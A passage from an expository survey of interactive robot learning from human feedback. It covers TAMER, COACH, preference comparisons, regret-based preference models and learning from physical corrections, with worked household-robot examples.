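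Policy Shaping ignores silence. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, kept the idea of evidence and added a description of the trainer's habits. Let ε be the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, μ⁺ the probability that they stay silent after an action they consider right, and μ⁻ the same for an action they consider wrong. Then silence has the probability

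- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong.

Their first algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), needs these habits as inputs, while their second, I-SABL, estimates them. Once the trainer's explicit feedback has made the correct action clear in some situations, I-SABL can check how often the trainer stayed silent there after right and wrong actions, and use those rates to interpret silence elsewhere.

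Loftin and colleagues tested SABL and I-SABL on the game in which a virtual dog chases off rats. The dog had to learn which of four directions to move in for each of twelve places where a rat could appear. In the first study, it learned all twelve in 53% of the sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. In the second study, where most trainers had experience with real dogs and many therefore only rewarded, the dog learned all twelve in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. Real people did the training and the interface was the same for every algorithm, so this is good evidence that how an algorithm interprets feedback makes a big difference. However, the task left little doubt about which move a reaction referred to, because each rat was a separate decision with two seconds to itself.

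### Comparing an action with the robot's usual behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues define advantage, the idea behind COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), with two quantities. Let Q(s, a) be the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, and let V(s) be the return if it simply behaves as usual from the start. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

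This formula explains why praise for a half-right action should turn into blame as the robot improves. Suppose the user always values leaving a dirty plate on the table at 0, putting it beside the dishwasher at 6, and putting it inside at 10. For a robot that nearly always leaves the plate on the table, V is close to 0, so putting it beside the dishwasher has an advantage of about +6. For a robot that nearly always loads the plate, V is close to 10, and the same action has an advantage of about −4. The sign changes when V passes 6. V is 6 if, for example, the robot loads the plate six times in ten and leaves it on the table the other four.

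COACH never calculates Q or V. It uses the user's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. After each reaction, COACH makes the update

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely, and the learning rate α sets the size of the change. "Good" makes the action more likely, "bad" makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) gives more weight to reactions to rare actions, which makes up for how seldom the user sees them.

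For a robot that acts many times a second, COACH adds a delay of d steps and a running record of recent decisions, the *eligibility trace* e. At each step t, the older contents of the trace fade by a factor λ, and the decision from d steps ago goes in:

e ← λe + ∇π(s₍t−d₎, a₍t−d₎) / π(s₍t−d₎, a₍t−d₎), and then θ ← θ + α f e.

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback matches the advantage. Users can't judge the advantage exactly without seeing the robot's policy, so they estimate it from what they have watched the robot do. The guarantee also doesn't cover users who say "good" to anything acceptable, as many people did when they trained virtual dogs. With such a user, COACH may stick for a long time with whichever acceptable action the robot tried first.

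### One plate, five mornings

The four interpretations give different results even on a very short record. Suppose that on each of five mornings the robot moves a dirty plate from the table, either to the counter beside the dishwasher or straight into the dishwasher. On the first three mornings it puts the plate on the counter, and the user says "good" because they are pleased that it has done anything at all. On the fourth it puts the plate straight into the dishwasher, and the user says "good" again. On the fifth it goes back to using the counter, and the user says "bad" because they now know it can load the plate directly. Whenever the plate is on the counter, the robot's next action is to load it into the dishwasher, and the user says "good" to that too.

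| What "good" counts as | Counter | Straight in | Sixth morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward to add up | −0.06 + 0.84 = 0.78 | 0.50 | Counter |
| A label (TAMER) | −0.06 | 0.50 | Straight in |
| Evidence (Policy Shaping, C = 0.8) | 3 − 1 = 2 votes | 1 vote | Counter, with probability 80% |
| An advantage (COACH, α = 1) | 32% | 68% | Straight in, with probability 68% |

TAMER's predictions start at 0, and the step size is 0.5. Three praises raise the prediction for the counter to 0.875, and the single "bad" then lowers it to −0.06, below the 0.50 for putting the plate straight in.

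The robot that adds up rewards uses the same predictions but looks one step further. From the counter it can collect another "good" for loading the plate. It has already received four of those, so it predicts 0.94, which the usual discount of 0.9 reduces to 0.84. The robot therefore still takes the detour, even though the user has just objected to it. One more "bad" would be enough to make it stop.

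Policy Shaping only counts praise and scolding, so the three early praises outweigh the later scolding. The user would have to say "bad" once more to make the two actions equally likely, and twice more to make the dishwasher more likely. Responding this slowly helps if the user said "bad" by mistake, but the user in this example meant it.

COACH starts with both actions equally likely, and three praises raise the probability of choosing the counter to 87%. The one "good" for putting the plate straight in lowers it to 54%, a large drop because the robot had only a 13% chance of choosing that action. The final "bad" lowers it to 32%.

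The record makes TAMER look better than it should in one way, because a robot running TAMER would not have tried the dishwasher on the fourth morning. TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, which after three praises would have been using the counter. The user would have had to start scolding the robot for that before it tried anything better.

Suppose that on the sixth morning the robot puts the plate on the counter and the user says nothing. TAMER, Policy Shaping and COACH learn nothing from the silence. The robot that adds up rewards records a 0, which is better than the −0.06 it predicted, so it rates the counter slightly higher. SABL, with an error rate ε of 0.2, gives the same result as Policy Shaping up to this point. If SABL is also given that this user stays silent after 10% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones, the probability that the counter is correct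 falls from 80% to 58%.

### The TurtleBot and the praise that backfired

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. A co-author trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. COACH applied each reaction to the decision made six steps, or 0.198 seconds, earlier. For +1 and −1, they set λ to 0.95, so a decision half a second before that one counted for less than half as much. For +4, which was meant to praise a whole stretch of behaviour at once, they set λ to 0.9999, so a decision two minutes earlier still counted for about 70% as much.

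The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time it took to check them. Three were simple:

- following a pink ball
- keeping a set distance from the ball
- hiding from the ball

The other two behaviors needed more elaborate teaching. The trainer got the robot to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder by teaching it to approach each one and then turn away. To get it to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then leading it to the cylinder with the ball and rewarding the whole trip with +4.

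TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It also kept forgetting what it had learned, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case that shows why. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still in front of the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once for doing so.

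With TAMER, praise can make a robot stop doing what it was praised for. Suppose TAMER predicts +4 for staying, because all those quick rewards added up, and +3 for driving forward. A single +1 for staying is 3 less than predicted, so with a step size of 0.5 the prediction falls to 2.5, and the robot drives forward instead. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The problem would come up constantly in a home, where a user may cheer the first time the robot leaves a half-full mug alone and murmur "good" the tenth time.

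The unlearning case is convincing because it follows directly from how TAMER works. The wider comparison is weaker evidence because the trainer had helped design COACH and used teaching strategies that the algorithm was built to exploit. The results are also purely qualitative, and the researchers had designed the robot's visual features around the colours of those two objects.

### Learning from raw images

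Both robots depended on features that engineers had chosen for the task. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network that works from images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where self-taught programs do badly even after tens of millions of steps.

A network like this normally needs far more data than one person can supply, so the researchers did two things to reduce the amount needed from people. Before anyone gave feedback, they used images from random play to train part of the network to compress two successive screens, 51,200 pixel values in all, into 100 numbers. They also stored every reaction with the actions it might have been about, those taken 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, and had the program learn from this stored feedback again every ten steps.

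Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER program to play Bowling for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the programs overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and by the end six of the nine programs bowled better than their trainers. Five other people trained the original TAMER on the same images, and it learned nothing useful. Deep TAMER's result supports the old argument for asking people to judge, since these trainers could recognise better bowling than they could produce. However, everybody agrees on what a good result in Bowling is and can see it within seconds.

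If users' standards rise, a program that keeps replaying old reactions, such as three early praises for putting the plate on the counter, will be slow to learn from the later "bad". *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar problem in D-COACH, an algorithm that learns from a teacher's corrections to the robot's movements. Replaying old corrections could push the policy in the wrong direction, but keeping only the recent ones made the robot fit its last few attempts too closely.

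Other recent work addresses problems that the early algorithms left open. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) returns to TAMER and examines how a robot's appearance relates to people's tendency to overpraise. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes having the teacher indicate how an action should change, for example by picking from a few options, on the grounds that this is nearly as easy as saying "good" or "bad" and more informative. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) deals with people who step in late. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distinguishes TAMER, which uses predicted feedback in place of a reward, from Policy Shaping and COACH, which use feedback to guide the policy.

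### Somebody has to watch

These algorithms all need a user who pays close attention. Warnell and colleagues collected about 1,000 reactions in each 15-minute session, or roughly one a second. Even Nexi, which had only two numbers as input and four possible movements, needed several minutes of continuous teaching per behaviour from the method's inventor. If users had to react every second while a robot cleared the table, it would be easier to clear it themselves.

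If the user looks away, the robot can keep using what it has learned, but it can't learn anything more from them. A method that OpenAI and DeepMind introduced in 2017 instead lets people judge pairs of recorded clips when they have time. Warnell and colleagues point out that its learner ran through around 10 million steps in a simulator while people were answering, whereas Deep TAMER needed only thousands of steps and an ordinary laptop.

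## Learning a reward function from choices between behaviours

A *comparison* is a user's choice of the better of two recorded clips. The robot fits a reward model to these comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on that model.

Comparisons avoid some of the problems with praise and ratings. The user doesn't have to decide whether a clip deserves a 6 or an 8, and a user whose standards have risen will judge both clips more harshly but can still say which is better. The user's reaction time doesn't matter either, although the robot still has to work out what in the clips led to the user's choice.

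### From a choice to a probability

People sometimes pick the worse clip, so the robot can't treat an answer as certain. Most researchers use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(user picks A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))].

R(A) is the sum of the rewards in clip A, and β is the *rationality parameter*. Only the difference between the two sums matters. The user picks at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the better clip when β is very large. With β = 1, the user picks the better clip 73% of the time if the sums differ by one point, and 95% of the time if they differ by three. A user who chooses this way is *noisily rational*. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so researchers often set β to 1.

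Suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions for clearing the kitchen table. "Empty" gives one point for each object the robot clears. "Unfinished" gives one point for clearing the plate but subtracts two for clearing a half-full mug. In clip A the robot clears both the plate and the mug, and in clip B it clears only the plate.

| Reward function | Clip A | Clip B | Chance that the user picks B (β = 1) |
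|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Unfinished | −1 | 1 | 88% |

The robot starts with a probability of 50% for each reward function, and the user picks B. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under that reward function and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The probability of "Unfinished" rises to 0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or 77%. If the user gave the same answer for a second pair with the same scores, the probability would rise to 91%.

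The size of the update depends on β. If the robot assumed a β of 0.2, the first answer would raise the probability to only 57%, while a β of 5 would raise it to over 99%. A robot that overestimates β will draw firm conclusions from a mistaken answer. A user whose mistakes don't follow the formula can also mislead it.

### Asking, fitting and practising

No one could list every candidate reward function for a complicated task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network as the reward model instead and trained it in a loop:

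1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program records it.
2. The program cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recordings and shows a person two of them.
3. The person picks one, says they are equally good, or says they can't compare them. The program discards the last kind of answer.
4. The program adjusts the reward model so that the choice formula gives the answers collected so far as high a probability as possible.
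5. The robot practises with the reward model's scores as its rewards, and the program shows people clips of the new behaviour.

In step 4, the program minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to each answer. For the mug, the loss is 1.31 if the model gave the user's choice a probability of 27%, and 0.13 if it gave 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which gives every answer a probability of at least 5%. Without this assumption, mistakenly choosing a behaviour scored ten points lower would have a probability of 1 in 22,000, and the program would distort the reward model to make that answer more probable.

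| Task | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned the behaviour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

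This was a turning point because people had to judge less than 1% of what the learner did. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, the answers for one Atari game cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Most of the contractors knew nothing about the algorithm, which suggests that lay users could give this kind of feedback too. However, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the only tasks without a ready-made score, which are the last three in the table and include the backflip.

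The program has to keep asking for comparisons because, as its policy improves, the robot gets into situations that the earlier clips didn't show. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, the agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Similarly, if a kitchen robot's user had compared only clumsy early attempts, the reward model might include little beyond a penalty for dropping plates, which the robot could avoid by holding a plate forever.

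All of this practice took place in simulation. A real robot can't rehearse millions of movements with the family's crockery. It also can't film a mistake, such as pouring away the tea, without making it, so it would need a simulator or animated clips to ask people about such mistakes.

### Which question to ask next

A household working at the contractors' speed would need between 35 minutes and an hour to make 700 comparisons. That is a lot to ask for one skill, so it helps to choose informative questions. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

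A more principled method, *volume removal*, aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used it to teach robots in 2017. Two years later Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, with Sadigh among them, showed that it has a basic flaw. If p is the probability the robot gives to one of the two answers, volume removal looks for the question with the highest value of

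1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This is highest when p is 50%, and p is always 50% when a robot shows the same clip twice. In a less extreme example, a robot that knows only that the user wants it to reach for plates at between 0 and 10 metres per second asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the highest *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the user would have in giving it:

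I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function).

H is the entropy in bits, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the average runs over the candidate reward functions. For the mug question above, the robot expects the user to pick clip B with a probability of 57%, so its uncertainty is 0.98 bits. The user's own uncertainty would be 0.84 bits if "Empty" were right and 0.53 bits if "Unfinished" were right, or 0.68 on average. The question therefore gains 0.30 bits. Here are the figures for that question and three others, with the same two candidates and β = 1:

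| Question | Robot's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Bits gained | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Clear the plate, or leave it? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.393 |
| Clear one half-full mug, or leave it? | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.489 |
| Clear three half-full mugs, or leave them? | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.499 |

Asking about the plate is useless because both reward functions predict the same answer. The question about three mugs is almost three times as useful as the question about one, because more is at stake and the user is less likely to answer by mistake. Volume removal ranks the identical clips first. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal has worked well in practice only because the search for the top-ranked question usually stops at one that ranks high but not first.

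Fifteen people tried both methods in simulations of driving and of tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people tried them with a real Fetch robot reaching between obstacles. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and volume removal produced several pairs of behaviours that they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from the information gain questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports that people give fewer wrong answers to information gain questions, and that the difference is largest in the first few questions, which speeds up later learning.

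The groups were small, and the robot had to learn only the weights of a few features that the researchers had chosen. The method also relies on the choice formula to predict which questions people will find hard. If the robot's β is too high, the formula will predict that hard questions are easy.

Bıyık and colleagues add two features that would suit a home. The user can answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers in simulation. The robot can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop asking when no remaining question would gain more than its penalty. If the penalty for the user's time were 0.2 bits per question, the robot would ask about the single mug but skip a question that gains 0.1 bits.

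### What people compare

The formula so far assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people don't judge short clips this way. They describe two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

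Something similar could happen with two clips of a robot at the kitchen table. In the first, the robot pushes a full mug to the very edge, and the clip ends. In the second, a mug is already toppling, and the robot catches it but spills a few drops, so it loses one point. The partial returns are 0 and −1, so the formula predicts that 73% of users will prefer the first clip, which ends with the mug about to fall.

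Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the *regret* of each clip, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the return that the best possible behaviour could still achieve from that moment. Say that V* is 10 while the mug is safe and 4 once it is on the edge. The first clip then has a regret of 10 − (0 + 4) = 6. In the second clip, V* is 9 at the start, because some tea will spill whatever the robot does, and 10 at the end. Its regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. If users choose by regret, 99.8% will prefer the catch.

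Regret is closely related to the advantage that COACH uses, but it compares the robot's actions with the best possible policy instead of the robot's current one. People who choose by regret therefore wouldn't change their answers just because the robot had improved.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models using a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. They taught people on Mechanical Turk the game's rules and rewards, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average loss, calculated as in step 4 of the loop, was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The geometric average of the probabilities assigned to people's actual answers was therefore about 54% for partial return and about 57% for regret. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to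 spot, which put regret at a disadvantage.

The regret model had a clearer advantage when the program had to learn from people's choices. It led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model when there were few comparisons, though both models always did so with large sets. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the comparisons only to help the partial return model, which did worse than moving at random without them.

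The two models of choice also provably differ in *identifiability*, which is whether enough feedback of the available kind could single out the right reward function. If people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If they choose by partial return, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every second until the table is clear. Adding 2 to every reward changes this to +1 per second. The totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so every comparison between such clips comes out as before. But the robot now earns the most by never clearing the table, whereas the true reward would make it hurry.

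### Guessing wrong about the user

Most systems assume partial return, and many work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people choose by regret and the program assumes partial return, the program learns the advantage of each action over the best possible policy instead of the reward function. This advantage is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other. A robot that treats these numbers as rewards will still behave optimally, and will learn to do so faster because it finds out at once whether each action was right.

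But a learned estimate has errors. If an error gives lifting the plate +0.1 and putting it back 0, the robot can again gain reward by repeating the two, and it may never finish the table. If every such loop has a negative total, the robot will instead try to end the task as soon as possible, even when it shouldn't. Knox and colleagues compared treating the estimate as a reward with taking the action that scores highest at each moment. In 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated answers, the two approaches performed differently in only 75, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these. So mistaking the estimate for a reward is usually harmless, but when it does harm, the robot may never finish or may finish too soon. Extending the training clips past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for the added stretch, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

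Chat assistants largely avoid the problem because their training treats each reply as a complete task, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct whether the score is a reward or an advantage. A robot that needs a hundred movements to clear a table can still have the problem.

Under the regret model, the user has to recognise the best possible behaviour to notice that the robot has fallen short of it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes instead that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the rewards they expect afterwards. The robot can still infer their goals, even though their expectations may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) builds on the same formula. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which the user only has to understand what the robot's present policy will lead to. This seems more realistic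 for someone who has watched the robot for a week but doesn't know what it could do at its best.

Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some people each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate one of the two, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The first two methods made people's answers fit the intended preference model much better, and the third helped in some settings. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the partial return training carried over. They suspect the regret training tired people out.

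Changing the wording of the question is the only one of these methods a home robot could easily use, because people won't take the time to learn what regret means. The robot could ask "Which time did I do the job better?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" It could also show complete clean-ups that start with the table in the same state. The user would have to watch for longer, but partial return and regret agree about such pairs when the results of the robot's actions are predictable.

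### Letting strangers guide the search

In the methods described so far, people's wrong answers affect the reward function that the robot tries to maximise. MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* describes how Marcel Torne and colleagues avoid this with HuGE (Human Guided Exploration). The robot is given a goal, such as an open kitchen cabinet, and people see two photos of what it has achieved so far and pick the one closer to the goal. One program uses their answers to choose which situations the robot should explore from next, and a separate program learns from the robot's own attempts how to reach goals.

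If several people mistakenly prefer a photo in which the robot has opened the microwave, a robot that maximises a learned reward may keep opening the microwave. A robot using HuGE only wastes some time exploring near the microwave. If nobody answers for an hour, the robot keeps exploring, but less efficiently.

In tests with real robot arms, 109 non-experts in 13 countries helped the arms learn to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. Labelling 30 images or videos took them less than two minutes. The arms learned faster than with other methods, and the non-experts' labels worked better than the researchers' own.

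Someone normally has to put everything back after each attempt. In a follow-up, GEAR, the robot learns to do this itself. If it has opened a cabinet, it closes the cabinet and tries again, so it can practise without a person in the room.

HuGE works well for goals that strangers can recognise in a photo, but strangers can't know that someone is coming back for the tea they left out. The photos also don't show how the robot got there, so people could prefer the result of a clean-up in which it chipped two plates. People's mistakes have little effect on what the robot learns, but a robot that explores freely in a real kitchen can still do a lot of damage.

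### Ratings, rankings and fewer questions

Users can give more information per answer by ranking several clips. Three clips can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking can carry up to 2.58 bits, or 0.86 per clip watched, whereas a comparison of two clips carries at most 1 bit, or 0.5 per clip. The choice formula extends to rankings because the robot can treat a ranking of three clips as a choice of the best one followed by a choice between the other two. Bıyık has used rankings to learn several reward functions at once from people who disagree. This would help in a family where one person wants the post left alone and another wants it filed.

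He has also developed ways for users to indicate how much better one clip is than another, or whether they want more or less of something, such as speed. He and his colleagues combined comparisons with ratings to find the gait each wearer of a lower-body exoskeleton preferred.

Ratings alone are harder to use than comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave their program the exact score of each clip instead of comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, because the scores varied so widely that they were hard for the reward model to predict. Neither was consistently better on the Atari games. They also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

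The number of answers a robot needs depends mostly on what it still has to learn. Bıyık and colleagues' participants answered 15 questions per method when the robot had to learn only a few weights, whereas Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons to train a reward model that started with no knowledge of the task. Better questions reduce the number in either case. Bıyık credits choosing questions by information gain with a tenfold improvement in data efficiency over the methods of the time, though he is assessing his own group's work.

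Recent methods reduce the number of questions further. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows people clips in which the robot clearly moves in different directions, and sends the robot to explore situations that people seem to like but it has rarely visited. It needed less feedback than five other methods on six simulated tasks and four real ones. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose informative questions in batches and prove guarantees about how well the robot will learn. In a home, batches would let the user answer all the day's questions in one sitting.

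*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups similar users and pools their answers, so each person gives fewer answers and one person's mistakes matter less. This should work for preferences that many people share, such as how fast a robot may move near them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) has the robot start with a rough reward function and use comparisons only to correct it. For the kitchen table, the rough version could already send dirty dishes to the dishwasher, so the user would only need to teach the robot about the mug, the drawing and the post.

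## Corrections, speech, facial reactions and the state of the house

A robot has to stop and ask for a comparison, but people also reveal what they want as they go about their day. A user may push the robot's arm lower, say "slower", frown as it reaches for the tea, or keep a child's drawing flat on the table for a month. Some of these signals carry more information than "good" or "bad", and others take no extra effort because the user would have given them anyway.

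### One formula for every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a robot can interpret all such signals in the same way, as a choice from a set of things the person could have done. The robot needs to know the set of options, C, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The probability that a user with reward function r chooses option c is then

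P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C.

This is the formula for comparisons with more than two options. The work lies in deciding what the options are and what each one stands for:

| Signal | What the user could have done | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the arm | Push it any distance in any direction, or not at all | The planned path, bent to pass through the new point |
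| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | What it did so far, followed by standing still |
| "Bad" | Say "good" or "bad" | What the user had expected the robot to do |
| An instruction | Say anything the robot understands | Any behaviour that fits the words |

Suppose the robot is carrying the half-finished mug of tea 40 centimetres above the table, and the user pushes the arm down by 20 centimetres. The robot is considering two reward functions: "Low", which subtracts a point for every 10 centimetres of height, and "Any height", which ignores height. For simplicity, assume the user can only push the arm down by 20 centimetres, push it up by 20 centimetres or do nothing. Under "Low", these options score −2, −6 and −4, so with β = 1 the user pushes down with a probability of 87%. Under "Any height", that probability is 33%. If the robot initially gave each reward function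 a probability of 50%, the push raises the probability of "Low" to 72%.

Not pushing is also a choice, and it lowers "Low" to 26%. But this assumes that pushing is free. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, subtract a penalty for the user's effort, and the size of that penalty changes what the robot should conclude:

| Cost of a push to the user | Probability of "Low" after a push down | Probability of "Low" after no push |
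|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 72% | 26% |
| 3 points | 86% | 44% |
| 10 points | 88% | 50% |

If the robot assumes that everyone can easily push its arm, it will treat stillness as approval, even from people with paralysis or others who find the arm hard to reach. If it accounts for how hard pushing is for these users, it correctly learns nothing from their stillness and needs another way to find out what they want.

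The formula also lets a robot combine signals by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues add that the user's choice of signal is also evidence of what the user wants. For example, a user who could have said "slower" but hit the off switch probably thought something was badly wrong.

Its weakness is that nobody observes the set of options. If the robot in the example hadn't considered an upward push, the downward one would have raised "Low" to 64% instead of 72%. That error is small, but Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

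### Pushing the arm

Under the most common way of controlling an arm near people, the arm gives way to a push like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. The user then has to push again at the next mug. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the robot's reward model is wrong, and they correct the model while the task is still going on:

1. The robot bends its planned path towards the push. The neighbouring points move too and the two ends stay fixed, which gives a path the user would presumably have liked better.
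2. It adds up each feature, such as closeness to the table, along the old path and along the bent one.
3. It changes the weight of each feature in proportion to the difference: θ ← θ + α[Φ(bent path) − Φ(old path)].
4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

The robot changes its reward model as well as its current path, so if a user pushes the mug closer to one table, the robot will also keep the mug closer to the next table.

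But few people can push a robot arm in a way that changes only one feature of its motion. Say the push raises closeness to the table, added up along the path, from 4 to 6, but also tips the mug a little, so that uprightness falls from 10 to 9. With α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.1. The robot will carry the next mug lower, but it will also be more likely to tilt it. Losey and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which assumes that each push is about a single feature and changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. In the example, the weight on uprightness would stay the same. If the accidental change is larger than the intended one, though, this rule will change the wrong weight.

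In simulations, the method did better than having the arm only give way or only bend its current path, and about as well as a fuller calculation that is too slow to run during a task. In a study with a real seven-jointed arm that started with the wrong objective, people taught it partway through the job and preferred it to an arm that didn't learn.

Both rules interpret each push separately, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how pushes are connected. A user might pull the arm away from the drawing, notice that it is now too close to the mug, and push it halfway back. Taken alone, the second push seems to show that the user wants the arm near the drawing.

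### Improving on the robot's plan

A user can also correct a plan before the robot carries it out, which is called *coactive learning*. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), the robot shows its best few paths in a simulator. The user clicks on one that is better than the robot's top-ranked path, or takes hold of the arm and moves one point of the path. The robot then updates its weights by nearly the same rule as for a push. An advantage over correcting the robot in mid-air is that the tea doesn't spill during the correction.

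The user's improvement doesn't have to be a good path, only a better one. Suppose that each correction closes on average a fraction α of the gap between the robot's path and the best one. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate above.) Jain and colleagues prove that after T corrections

average regret ≤ K / (α√T) + (average shortfall) / α,

where K is a constant and the shortfall measures how far the corrections miss that standard. If the user closes a tenth of the gap each time instead of half, the first term takes 25 times as many corrections to shrink to the same size. If the user's corrections keep falling short, the second term never goes away.

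The researchers tested the robot's ranking of household paths against experts' ratings. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the robot's top-ranked path earned an average of 85% of the best available path's rating. Preferences written by engineers reached 44%. An algorithm that treated every correction as perfect reached 54%, which is a good reason to expect users to be imperfect.

Five students then trained a Baxter robot on checkout tasks, and two trained a PR2 on household ones. They needed about three clicks and two arm corrections per task, and relied more on arm corrections when the task was hard. Training Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task, which is acceptable for a job the robot will do every day. The two household users already knew the simulation software, so their results are weak evidence of how well novices would do.

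The robot's features described objects as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. With these it could learn not to carry water over a laptop, but no number of corrections could have taught it to leave an unfinished drink where it was, because it had no feature for "unfinished".

### Saying "slower"

From a spoken comparison such as "slower" or "further from the cup", the robot learns which feature to change but not by how much. A push does show the amount, but the robot has to guess which of several changes the user cared about. If the robot has four features and the user may want more or less of each, there are eight possible spoken messages, so each can carry up to three bits, compared with one for "bad".

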